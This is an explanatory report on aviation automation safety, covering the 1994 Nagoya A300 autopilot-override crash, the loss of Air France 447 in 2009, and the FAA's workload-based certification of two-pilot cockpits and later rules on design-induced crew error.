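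The bulletin asked airlines to make the change at the earliest opportunity, where they had the staff and facilities, and estimated that the work on each aircraft would take an hour and a half. But it listed the new disconnection under "operational benefits and/or passenger comfort", next to a smoother ride in turbulence, so an engineer reading it would have had little reason to connect the change with the aircraft that had pitched up steeply over Moscow.

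China Airlines received the notice on 29 July. Its engineers judged that the work was not urgent and decided to modify each computer when it next needed repair. The airline had 18 of these computers, including six spares, for its six aircraft, and had sent eight for repair in 1992. At that rate, modifying them all would have taken more than two years. No computer failed between the notice and the accident, so the airline modified none.

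A more urgent approach might have worked, but with little time to spare. The computer manufacturer's repair shop in Singapore did not start doing the modification until December 1993, less than five months before the crash. After Taiwan's aviation authority ordered the work in May 1994, China Airlines finished its fleet in about four months.

The modification would very probably have prevented the accident. Above 400 feet, the new software would have disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied 15 kilograms of force against it. The first officer applied about 20 kilograms to move the elevators, and the aircraft was well above 400 feet. The Commission reached the same conclusion, and the NTSB thought that either automatic disconnection or a warning that the tailplane was moving would probably have prevented the accident.

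### What each party knew

Airbus knew about all three incidents and understood the mechanism. It had warned airlines by bulletin, by telex and at a 1990 conference in Cairo. According to the French investigators, two China Airlines representatives attended the conference. But the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought Airbus had been slow to produce the modifications and had never systematically explained the technical background.

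France's civil aviation authority, which was responsible for certifying the design, could have made the change compulsory. The French investigators defended its decision not to. They said that no official body had taken part in the 1985 inquiry, and that the Finnish and German reports on the later incidents had blamed operational causes and had not asked for a different autopilot, so better training and a clearer manual had seemed sufficient. This fairly describes the advice the authority had received, but the authority also had evidence of two go-around incidents, two years apart, with the same mechanism.

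The pilots probably knew the least about overpowering the autopilot. China Airlines had used a report on the Moscow incident in training, but that was before either man joined the A300-600R fleet. The captain's simulator checklist contained no exercise on overriding the autopilot in a go-around. The first officer's instructor had ticked off such an exercise in 1992, but the Commission could not establish what it had involved.

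Both pilots had also trained in a Thai International simulator. Taiwan's representative said that when a pilot overrode the autopilot in this simulator, the tailplane moved with the pilot's push, not against it as in the real aircraft. If that is right, any practice at overriding the autopilot there would have taught them that it worked. The Commission could not determine whether this affected the accident.

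### Crew, training or design

The French investigators stressed basic flying. They argued that a pilot who does not understand what the autopilot is doing should disconnect it, and that a pilot who feels a heavy force on the column should trim it away. This is a strong point, because the tailplane stayed at its limit for 22 seconds after the first officer switched the autopilots off, although the trim switches now worked. The captain then used the switches only intermittently. He had also taken over late, after watching the first officer struggle with the mode for most of a minute.

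Taiwan's representative replied that the crew had few useful cues. Only the first officer could feel the column, and the extra thrust from the go lever had already made it heavy before the tailplane moved. The French thought the manual's warnings perfectly clear, but the Commission found that it described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot and then prohibited it when the autopilot was working normally. A pilot who suspects a fault has no easy way to know which instruction applies.

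The Commission listed twelve contributing factors rather than a single cause. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya airport* reported that it blamed the aircraft's design, pilot error and the airline's training. The crew made serious mistakes, but four crews in under ten years had pushed against the same kind of autopilot without realising what the tailplane was doing. That makes the design a better target for prevention than individual pilots, and training is a weak substitute for changing the design.

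### Changes to the override

Nine days after the crash, Airbus warned all operators that pilots should never keep working against an engaged autopilot, and should expect the aircraft to be out of trim when they disconnected the autopilot after overriding it. The second instruction matters because "disconnect if in doubt" does not include moving the tailplane back.

In August 1994 France ordered airlines to revise the flight manual and install the modification within 24 months. The FAA gave American operators 60 days to make the modification. Airbus reclassified its notice as mandatory that December. The FAA's wider review of automated cockpits followed in 1996.

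The rule still left a gap below 400 feet, where the NTSB worried that the tailplane would have time to reach its limit before landing. GSAC's *Airworthiness Directive 94-185-165(B) R2* (1996), a French order to airlines, refers to a further modification that made column force disconnect the autopilot there too. Airbus had maintained in 1994 that older A300s didn't need a modification because their design was different, but EASA's *Introduction of autopilot disconnection by stick force* (2004) required most of them to have this feature in every phase of flight. A follow-up order, EASA's *Flight controls* (2005), noted that the A310, the A300-600 and the older A300s with two-pilot cockpits already had a similar change.

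The NTSB also wanted an alert whenever the tailplane moved, whatever the cause. French investigators considered this unnecessary once pushing the column would disconnect the autopilot. An incident at Paris Orly in September 1994 gives some support to each side. An A310 crew had disconnected the autopilot but left the automatic thrust on, and the engines unexpectedly added power. A pilot pushed the column forward while manually trimming the tailplane almost fully nose-up. The nose rose to 59 degrees and the aircraft stalled, and the crew recovered at 830 feet. Automatic disconnection could not have helped because the autopilot was already off, but the whooler had sounded for ten seconds without stopping the pilot.

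## Taking over when the autopilot disconnects: Air France 447, 2009

After Nagoya, the French investigators advised pilots to disconnect a puzzling autopilot and fly by hand. On Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected itself, as Airbus had designed it to when the airspeed readings no longer matched. The design relied on a much older safeguard, the pilot, who should be able to take over at any moment, hold the aircraft steady and work out what has gone wrong. Neither of the copilots at the controls had trained to do this at cruising altitude.

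### From disconnection to impact

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying had 807 hours on the type and the monitoring pilot had 4,479. They were flying at night, in cloud at about 35,000 feet, near a cluster of tropical storms.

An airliner's computers work out its airspeed partly from the air pressure in pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked all three of the A330's probes, and for up to a minute the cockpit displays showed speeds that were far too low. The times below come from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau.

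| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, and the automatic thrust soon follows. The pilot flying takes control and pulls the nose up. |
| 02:10:10 | The stall warning sounds twice, for a second or less each time. |
| 02:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| 02:10:36 | The left airspeed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 fewer than before. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and climbing. |
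| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects full power and keeps pulling. |
| About 02:11:06 | All three airspeed displays agree again, at 185 knots. |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the warning stops, with the aircraft at about 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the Atlantic, killing everyone on board. |

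A wing stalls when its *angle of attack*, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Past a critical value, a steeper angle produces less lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's computers normally limit the angle of attack so that the aircraft cannot stall, even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. They do this in *normal law*, the usual set of rules by which they turn stick movements into control movements. When the airspeed readings disagreed, the computers changed to a version of *alternate law* that has a stall warning but no such limit. The crew therefore lost the autopilot, reliable airspeed readings and their protection against stalling at almost the same moment.

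The pilot flying caused the climb. He raised the nose to 11 degrees in about ten seconds, and at one point the aircraft was climbing at 7,000 feet per minute, a rate it could reach at that height only by losing speed. In a BEA simulation, an aircraft left alone rolled gradually to one side but kept roughly the same pitch and altitude. He did have to correct the roll, and he may have pulled at first because the blocked probes also made his altimeter reading drop by about 330 feet. The investigators thought surprise could explain this first reaction fairly easily, but they found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. The monitoring pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough.

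### Why the stall warning stopped and restarted

The A330's stall warning sounds when the angle of attack exceeds a threshold, which falls as the aircraft flies faster. At cruising speed the angle of attack is normally only about 1.5 degrees below the threshold, so turbulence can trigger the warning briefly in alternate law. On Flight 447, falsely low speed readings raised the threshold to about 10 degrees for short periods. This ended the early warnings too soon, when they should have lasted several seconds, and made them easier to dismiss as false alarms.

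After its long continuous spell, the stall warning stopped and restarted ten times because of a different part of the design. If all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle of attack as invalid and silenced the warning, because the sensors need enough airflow to work and Airbus wanted to avoid false alarms. The angle of attack was now over 40 degrees, which made the measured speeds fall below 60 knots even though the probes were clear of ice. When the pilot flying pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again. At least twice he responded by pulling back, and it stopped. Anyone judging by the sound could easily have concluded that pulling back helped.

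This reversal probably did more to confuse the captain than to cause the crash. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover by the time he returned to the cockpit. The earlier 54 seconds matter more because the warning was working properly then and no pilot mentioned it.

The investigators could not establish why the pilots did not heed the stall warning, but the pilots had several other signals to deal with. A different alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. The flight director's crossed bars had vanished when the speed readings failed, then reappeared, indicating a climb. The pilot flying may also have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He said he had the impression of speed, reduced the engines to idle and tried to extend the airbrakes. He may have mistaken the shaking that comes with a stall for a sign of excessive speed. On the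 A330 this shaking occurs only near a stall, but the copilots' theory courses had linked it with both.

### The airspeed drill

Air France had a drill for unreliable airspeed. If the fault put the flight in danger, the crew was supposed to switch off the autopilot, flight directors and automatic thrust from memory and set a known nose angle and engine power. Each combination of angle and power produces a predictable speed, so a pilot can fly safely without an airspeed indicator. If the aircraft was already stable, the crew was supposed to go straight to a written procedure with more exact settings. In cruise, the memory steps called for a nose angle of 5 degrees, but the pilot flying reached more than twice that.

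To use the drill, a crew had to recognise the fault, judge how dangerous it was and choose the right version. All three pilots had practised it once in a simulator in the 15 months before the accident, in very different conditions:

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Shortly after take-off | About 35,000 feet |
| Flight controls | Normal law | Alternate law |
| Alarms | None | Several, including the stall warning |
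| Fault messages | None | Many, but none naming the airspeed fault |
| Surprise | Little or none | Severe |

Air France had chosen take-off because an airspeed fault near the ground leaves the least room for error. The choice was sensible, since no airline can practise every fault in every phase of flight, but it may have taught pilots that the memory steps were for avoiding the ground. Airbus encouraged much the same view in September 2008, when it told Air France that crews should use the memory steps only if safety was at risk, which was not the case in cruise. Air France's written procedure, used without the memory steps, included no reminder to switch off the flight directors.

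The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed and changed the flight-control law as a result. But the central display, where pilots are trained to look for a diagnosis, listed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. Bainbridge had asked for automatic systems to fail obviously, but here the pilots could see that the autopilot had disconnected without being shown why. Both copilots said within seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings, yet neither called for the drill.

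### The stall drill

Under the stall drill, pilots were to lower the nose and apply full power at the first sign of a stall, and they expected to lose very little height. The copilots had practised responding to an approaching stall when they qualified on the smaller A320, but at about 10,000 feet and knowing the warning was coming. They did not repeat the exercise when they converted to the A330 or in their yearly refresher training.

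Near 38,000 feet the engines have little spare thrust, so full power cannot get the aircraft out of a stall unless the crew also descends. The pilot flying applied full power and held the nose at around 12 degrees. The BEA suggested that he may have been remembering the 12.5 degrees in the stall-warning procedure for take-off, though he never said so. If so, he remembered part of the procedure accurately but used it in the wrong phase of flight.

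Pilots could not have practised a full stall properly in the simulators of the time, because the simulators' manufacturers had no flight data from beyond the approach to a stall and could not reproduce how a real aircraft would behave. Airbus's training manual also described practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as superfluous, because the aircraft had automatic protections. The clearest flaw in the inherited safeguard is that airlines trained pilots less in a skill that the protections made less necessary in normal law, even though the computers could withdraw those protections at the moment the autopilot disconnected.

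### Earlier losses of airspeed

The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and the stall warning sounded in nine. The longest continuous loss of reliable readings lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds. Every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. Most crews held roughly their cruising attitude or descended, and altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet except in deliberate descents.

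These crews flew well, though the investigators found no sign that any of the thirteen had used the memory steps or the written procedure. Four had not recognised the fault as unreliable airspeed. Accounts from 17 crews in similar incidents, two of which were also among the thirteen, help explain why crews didn't use the drill. Some found it hard to choose a procedure amid so many warnings. Others were sure the airspeed was wrong and saw no use for a drill about doubtful airspeed. Many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with the situation.

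A more troubling incident came in November 2003, when ice blocked at least two probes on an A330 flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. When the autopilot disconnected, both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them as far as it would go, and the nose rose to 13 degrees. But they pushed forward hard when the stall warnings sounded, and the plane's altitude changed by less than 600 feet. It seems that pilots on other flights also pulled back at first, but that only the crew of Flight 447 kept pulling through a long stall warning.

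Air France pilots reported nine such incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, seven of them with a stall warning, and two captains wrote that the failure could be destabilising. The airline interviewed most of the pilots involved and decided in autumn 2008 that there was no immediate danger. That November it described the incidents in a note to crews but did not repeat the drill or say when to use it.

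Air France, Airbus and the regulators concentrated on the probes. New ones, which seemed to cope better with ice, reached Air France on 26 May 2009, and mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May, two days before the accident. Flight 447 still had the old type. Replacing the probes was a good response to the icing, but crews were also not using the drill, and nobody noticed this failure while working on the probes. Each flight had landed safely, so nobody had reason to ask whether the drill had helped.

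Pilots also made this mistake in much less automated aircraft. In December 1974, the crew of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 forgot to turn on the heating for their pitot probes. As the probes iced up, the displayed speed rose. The pilots mistook the stall warning for the shaking of an aircraft flying too fast, raised the nose to slow down, and stalled. Automation therefore cannot fully explain the loss of Flight 447. It contributed because several aids shut off together, on an aircraft whose pilots rarely had to fly without them.

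### What airline pilots remember

Research suggests that some flying skills fade faster than others. In a 1971 study, R. F. Mengelkoch, J. A. Adams and C. A. Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. The trainees had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and move the controls, but had become much worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

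*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in working airline pilots. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a full simulator with the autopilot, then by hand following the flight director, and then by hand without it.

The 16 pilots mostly handled the aircraft well, although only two said they even sometimes practised without any of these aids. During the arrival, pilots using the autopilot missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds by more than 10 knots. Pilots flying by hand with no flight director missed 7 of 48, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did worse in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, when pilots in one of the two manual conditions missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

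The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. Stephen Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the aircraft's position without it was "flat-out intellectual work". Only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point at which a crew must abandon an approach if it cannot see the runway, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards.

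In one test that closely resembled the problem on Flight 447, every airspeed indicator in the cockpit was wrong in the same way. All 16 pilots noticed something odd and 15 diagnosed the fault, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, and only five added power. Half set off no more than two warnings before they had the problem under control, while the others set off between four and thirteen.

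Recognising the fault was evidently not enough, because a pilot also has to stop using the faulty instrument and fly by something else. The Flight 447 crew's behaviour is therefore less surprising, since they too announced the loss of airspeed early. But most of the simulator pilots pushed the nose down when the warning came, unlike the pilot flying on Flight 447.

The study has several limits. The 16 pilots were volunteers, and because Casner and colleagues did not know how well each had performed years earlier, the study measured their current skill, not how much it had declined. The researchers also told the copilot not to point out problems and switched off the alerts that would normally identify a failed instrument. Both changes made the tests harder than an ordinary flight, though the A330's display did not identify the airspeed fault either.

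Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more from the flight set off more stall warnings in the airspeed test, with a correlation of 0.76. The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the automation may lose practice at reasoning about the flight. But people who are easily distracted might do worse both at following the flight and in the airspeed test. A correlation among 16 pilots is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

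### Whether the pilots forgot how to fly

There is some evidence that the crew had forgotten how to fly. The pilot flying handled the aircraft with large, abrupt movements unsuited to high altitude. An internal Air France safety review in 2006 had found that some long-haul pilots had weak flying skills. Long-haul work also gives pilots little practice. In the six months before the accident, the pilot flying had flown 368 hours and made 16 landings.

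But the pilots could only have forgotten the skills they needed if they had once learned them. Both copilots knew how to hold an aircraft level and had learned about stalls in light aircraft. They had not practised hand-flying an airliner in thin air, where small movements of the stick have large effects, or responding there to an unexpected stall warning. More hand-flying on approach would have kept their general handling fresh, but it would not have taught them either of these skills.

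The two pilots also stopped working well together. The pilot flying never said what height or nose angle he was aiming for, and the monitoring pilot could not easily see his stick movements in the dark. At one point the monitoring pilot took control and the pilot flying took it back almost at once, but neither announced the change. When the captain returned to the cockpit, neither pilot could tell him what had happened.

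The usual safety model relies on the crew first to steady the aircraft and then to diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. The BEA concluded that these steps are likely to fail together. A crew that fails to steady the aircraft will probably also fail at the diagnosis, because the flight path is now changing for reasons other than the original fault, and without a diagnosis the crew can't use the written procedures. This explanation fits the evidence better than lost handling skill alone. It also accounts for the earlier incidents, in which crews kept the aircraft steady and the missing diagnosis did little harm.

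### Changes to stall and manual-flying training

In 2011 the BEA recommended that the European regulator require regular exercises in flying by hand, in approaches to a stall and in stall recovery, including at high altitude. It also asked European and American regulators to consider requiring a display of the angle of attack, which the A330's pilots could not see directly. This display might have given the crew a visible reason to believe the stall warning.

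Training for full stalls needed better simulators. After a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed in February 2009, the NTSB recommended that simulators reproduce full stalls accurately enough for pilots to practise recovering from them. A working group led by Britain's Royal Aeronautical Society was also studying the problem when the final report on Flight 447 came out. The group favoured repeating the training throughout a pilot's career, with some practice in real aerobatic aircraft. It also warned that an inaccurate simulator could teach pilots the wrong response.

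Training pilots to handle surprise is harder. Managers at Airbus and Air France told the investigators that pilots soon learn which failures a simulator session will contain and prepare for them. Air France pilots said the airspeed exercise had involved little or no surprise, and that everyone expected the crew to decide to use the drill. An airline could add stall recovery at 37,000 feet to the same kind of session and still leave its pilots unprepared for a stall warning on a quiet night flight.

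Casner and colleagues found reason to doubt that more practice alone is enough. Seven of their 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in refresher training, but they handled the instrument failures no better than the rest. The comparison is small, relies on pilots' memories of their training, and does not cover exercises designed to surprise them. The researchers suspected that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which would not prepare a pilot for an unfamiliar one. They recommended more frequent practice at the thinking tasks and closer monitoring of the automation in normal flight, though they were not sure that people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

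A fair test of the new training would give crews an unexpected airspeed failure in cruise and compare those who had done the new exercises with those who had not. Passing a scheduled stall exercise is weaker evidence, because the copilots of Flight 447 had completed all the required training.

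## Certifying cockpits by pilot workload: from three crew to two, 1981 to 2025

Before an airline can fly a new aircraft design, a regulator has to certify that it meets the safety rules, including one on crew size. Since 1965 the FAA has decided whether a cockpit needs two people or three mainly by *workload*, meaning how much the crew has to do in the time available. The agency kept this test as computers took over more of the flying.

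The test assumes that a crew with time and attention to spare is safe. But a pilot with plenty of time can still misunderstand a mode, and a workload test isn't designed to catch that. The carried-over procedure was the regulator's, and it worked by the most obvious measure, since flying kept getting safer after airlines removed the third crew member from the cockpit.

### The flight engineer's seat

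A flight engineer looked after the engines, fuel and other systems from a separate panel. From 1948, US rules required one on every new airliner with a take-off weight above 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the FAA replaced this limit with a list of factors to consider, such as navigation, collision avoidance, and the number, urgency and complexity of the crew's procedures. A manufacturer could then try to show that a crew of two was enough.

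Two-pilot jets such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 followed, despite strong opposition from pilots' unions. United Airlines had to fly its 737s with three people in the cockpit until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

In August 1980 the FAA certified the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, later renamed the MD-80, for two pilots. Boeing was planning the same for its 757 and 767. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, objected. The government averted a walkout by reaching an agreement with the union, as The Christian Science Monitor noted in *For the record (4)*. President Reagan then appointed a three-man task force to settle the question within 120 days.

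*Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) described both sides of the dispute over crew size. The unions wanted a third crew member to share the work when it piled up unexpectedly, look out for other aircraft and help if a pilot fell ill. They also doubted that automation was as reliable as its makers promised, or that it always reduced the work. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third crew member with little to do would get bored and distract the other two. Each side accused the other of protecting its income, but McLucas and colleagues thought both were sincere about safety.

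### How Douglas and the FAA measured workload

Douglas, the division that built the DC-9-80, used two methods. In a *time-line analysis*, engineers list the actions a crew must perform during a flight and compare the workload with that of an earlier aircraft. In a "mini-airline" test, Douglas and FAA pilots flew the aircraft on typical airline routes in busy airspace for three days in a row, with simulated equipment failures and pilot incapacitation. They rated the workload after each day, and all agreed that two pilots could operate the aircraft safely.

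The time-line analysis took no account of mental workload, as Douglas conceded. The FAA counted ten changes from the previous model that reduced workload. Nine of them removed a task. The tenth was a digital flight guidance system, which replaced the autopilot and several related devices. It counted as less work in the analysis because it needed fewer visible actions from the pilots, but two airline pilots who flew the aircraft testified that they still had to monitor it.

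ALPA also reviewed the daily logs from the mini-airline flights, which recorded numerous pilot errors even though workload had never been high. The union asked how many more errors the pilots would have made if they had been busy. The errors are also worrying because some of them may have had little to do with workload. If so, an aircraft could easily pass the workload test and still cause its pilots to make mistakes.

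McLucas and colleagues accepted some of these criticisms but replied that no method of measuring mental workload was generally accepted. ALPA's alternative, a count of the crew's duties, was worse because many of the duties came before take-off or after landing, when there was no hurry. The union also wanted each new aircraft tested in a full simulator with both two and three crew. The task force rejected this because differences in training, experience and personality would probably hide any effect of crew size.

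It concluded that experienced pilots' opinions might be the best measure available. This is a little uncomfortable, because McLucas and colleagues had also noticed that pilots tended to trust whichever crew size they were used to.

### The accident record in 1981

Both sides claimed that accident statistics supported them, so McLucas and colleagues compiled their own list of 230 accidents involving US passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a crew member as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

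| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two crew | Three crew |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person crews look better in the first three rows and worse in the last. The results differ because three-person crews flew longer trips. Dividing the rates per departure by the rates per hour gives an average flight of about 56 minutes for two-crew aircraft and 109 minutes for three-crew aircraft. Most accidents happen near airports, so departures are usually the fairer basis for comparison. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, which are not evidence about the effect of crew size.

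Reports of smaller errors, which pilots and controllers sent voluntarily to a confidential NASA system, gave the unions some support. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often per departure than three-person crews. When a three-person crew reported a near collision that it had seen in time to avoid, the third person had spotted the other aircraft first in 37 per cent of cases, about the share expected if all three were equally good lookouts.

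McLucas and colleagues gave these reports little weight because nobody had verified them and the crew size often had to be guessed from the pilot's account. They also pointed out that the difference in altitude errors did not show up in accidents or recorded rule violations.

They concluded that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable, and therefore that two-person crews were "at least as safe". The second claim is slightly stronger, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. But two-crew jets had by then made more than 19 million departures over 14 years, so a large difference would probably have shown up.

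### The decision

On 2 July 1981 the task force reported unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify a third. It thought the same might be true of the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

The task force (McLucas and colleagues) held that automation on the DC-9-80 had changed the number of the pilots' tasks "but not the nature", so the established test still applied. This was a fair judgement of an aircraft that closely resembled its predecessor, but it was harder to defend for the 757 and 767. The task force acknowledged that pilots of those aircraft might make different types of errors, yet found no reason to change the basic way of measuring workload. It expected the pilot's role to change significantly over the next 20 years, and asked the FAA and NASA to develop better methods before then.

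McLucas and colleagues also wanted airline pilots on certification teams, more use of simulators, and tests with several pieces of equipment not working at once. Such tests addressed a weakness in the case for two pilots. Airlines may dispatch an aircraft with certain items broken, and pilots complained that these sometimes included the automation that had justified removing the flight engineer.

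### Accident rates by aircraft generation

Two-pilot cockpits became normal on large jets, and the accident record since then has been good. Airbus sorts airliners into four generations. The third introduced cockpit screens and flight management computers. The fourth, which began with the A320 in 1988, added electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude, the protections that Flight 447 lost.

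Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports that fourth-generation aircraft have a 91 per cent lower rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight than third-generation aircraft. Fourth-generation aircraft had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025 and had no fatal accident of this kind in the preceding decade.

With that many flights, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But training, terrain warnings and air traffic control improved along with the cockpit, and new aircraft may go first to airlines that would have been safer anyway. The figures also come from Airbus, which has an interest in them. According to its *Discover the Four Generations of Commercial Jet Aircraft in 360°*, Airbus aircraft made 79 per cent of fourth-generation flights in 2025, so a comparison between generations is partly a comparison between Airbus and its competitors. The ten-year window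 also leaves out the 2009 loss of Flight 447, which used a fourth-generation aircraft.

For the dispute of 1981, the more important limitation is that third- and fourth-generation airliners are both flown by two pilots. The 91 per cent figure is therefore evidence about flight controls and can't show the effect of removing the flight engineer. The record does show that a highly automated airliner with two pilots can be extremely safe. The unions feared that two people would be too few, but any resulting harm has been too small to detect in accident statistics.

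### The FAA's review of automated cockpits

After the Nagoya accident in 1994, the FAA reviewed how it certified cockpits. It assembled a team from its own staff, NASA and the European aviation authorities, with advisers from three American universities. The team studied automated aircraft from Boeing, Airbus, McDonnell Douglas and Fokker, including the MD-80. In just over two years it produced the FAA's report *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996).

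The team read accident reports, research and pilots' confidential accounts of their own errors, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and pilots' groups. It ran no experiments. David Learmount of Flight International counted 24 accidents and serious incidents among the team's examples, of which 13 involved Airbus aircraft, six Boeing and three McDonnell Douglas. These counts can't be used to rank the manufacturers, because the team chose the cases as illustrations and did not adjust for how much each type flew.

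According to the review, the current generation of automated aircraft had generally been safer than the one before. But the worldwide accident rate had stayed at about two to three per million departures for 20 years, while flights had nearly doubled. Unless the rate fell, the number of crashes would keep rising with traffic.

Confusion about modes came up in the team's interviews about every aircraft it studied. The 1996 review traced this confusion to several features of the design:

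- **Too many modes.** A crew could descend in at least five different modes on some aircraft. No airline that commented on this used all the modes it had, but each mode existed because at least one airline had wanted it.
- **Changes that no pilot commanded.** Some aircraft switched modes by themselves, for instance on passing a speed limit. This had happened in the A310 incident at Paris Orly in 1994.
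- **Misleading buttons.** On some aircraft a mode's button lit up when a pilot pressed it, even if the mode had not engaged. The true indication was on a different panel.
- **Inconsistent names.** Airbus called one way of descending "open descent", while other manufacturers called nearly the same thing "flight level change".

Pilots also used automation in ways that designers and regulators had not expected. When certifying aircraft, regulators had assumed that a pilot in trouble would switch the automation off and fly by hand. In several recent cases, crews had instead turned the autopilot on to rescue them. The crew of an A310 tried this just before their aircraft crashed near Bucharest in 1995.

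The FAA's team criticised some procedures that airlines had copied from one aircraft type to another for uniformity, but that did not suit the new type. One example was leaving the automatic brakes off for a rejected take-off on an aircraft that had them. The team also objected to procedures that compensated for poor design. It included mode callouts among these when an airline relied on them as the main way for pilots to know which mode was active.

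### Workload as the main test

Fifteen years after the task force had asked for better methods, the FAA's certification rules still treated workload as the main question about human performance. The 1996 review called for regulators to examine how a design might cause errors as thoroughly as they examined workload. An examiner would ask which errors a cockpit makes likely, whether the crew would notice them, and what would happen if they didn't.

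Strasbourg was the review's clearest example. During certification of the A320, someone had pointed out that the panel showed descent angle and descent rate in confusingly similar ways. The certifiers accepted the design because they expected pilots to catch any mix-up through the older habit of cross-checking the mode display and their other instruments. The evidence before the accident was therefore better than the record of the certification flights suggests. A workload test could not have corrected this judgment, because entering the wrong number takes no more effort than entering the right one.

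Two features of the certification process made such problems hard to fix. Regulators mostly evaluated the cockpit during flight tests, when changing the design was expensive, so manufacturers sometimes wrote a new procedure instead. Applicants also argued, often successfully, that the FAA had accepted the same feature before. According to the review, this argument was sometimes a good one, but it could stop regulators from using what they had since learned.

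Stricter certification can also block safety improvements. In one example from the review, an airline wanted to add satellite navigation to its aircraft, which most people agreed would make flying safer, but dropped the project after the FAA set conditions it considered unjustified and too expensive. Error analysis was also much less developed than workload measurement, and the review acknowledged that acceptable methods could take a long time to produce. McLucas and colleagues had given much the same reason for keeping the old test, but it was less convincing by 1996.

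### Why the FAA's team wanted precursors

The team repeatedly heard that a certain feature must be safe because it had never caused an accident. An accident-free record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a confusing display causes one crash in every ten million flights, and the aircraft that have it make a million flights a year. After five years, the expected number of crashes is 0.5, and the chance of no crashes is e^−0.5, or about 61 per cent.

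The review therefore urged the FAA and the industry to make more use of precursors, including minor incidents, common errors and difficulties in training. In 1981, by contrast, the task force had set the altitude reports aside partly because accidents did not show the same pattern. Accidents are so rare that they might not have shown the pattern even if the extra errors were dangerous. But McLucas and colleagues had reason to question the quality of the reports. Voluntary reports show that a problem exists, but they are a poor guide to how common it is, because some pilots report more readily than others.

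Collecting precursors also depends on people being willing to share them. Major US airlines planned to start exchanging safety data on 22 January 1996 but did not, mainly because of legal worries. Even an airline that learns of a problem may not pay to fix it. The review found that airlines were unlikely to buy a safety improvement with no clear economic benefit unless an accident or serious incident forced them to. China Airlines' handling of the autopilot modification before the Nagoya crash fits this description.

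### Seventeen years to a new rule

European regulators made one change before the review was published, but the broader changes took much longer. They had required that force on the control column not disconnect the A300-600's autopilot during a go-around, so that a pilot could not disturb an automatic climb by accident. Learmount reported that they dropped this requirement in March 1996, nearly two years after Nagoya.

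| Step | Date | Time since the 1996 review |
|---|---|---|
| New US design rule for autopilots | April 2006 | Almost 10 years |
| Follow-up study by the FAA and industry under way | 2006 | 10 years |
| US rule on crew error caused by design | July 2013 | 17 years |
| Final report of the follow-up study | September 2013 | 17 years |

The autopilot rule replaced standards from 1964. As Lacagnina (2006) explained in a Flight Safety Foundation magazine, the rule requires that an autopilot create no hazard when a pilot tries to override it, and that its controls and displays minimise confusion about what the autopilot is doing.

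The FAA and its industry partners started the follow-up study partly because incident reports suggested that crews were still struggling with automation. The study was supposed to take about 30 months but took roughly seven years. Their 2013 report on flight path management found that pilots often catch and correct problems before they become dangerous, which accident statistics don't record. It also found that mode confusion and weaknesses in flying by hand persisted.

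The rule on crew error, 14 CFR 25.1302, came closest to what the 1996 review had recommended. It requires cockpit equipment to behave predictably and, as far as practicable, to help the crew manage errors reasonably expected in service. It doesn't cover lapses in manual flying skill or deliberate misconduct. Europe had adopted a similar rule in 2007.

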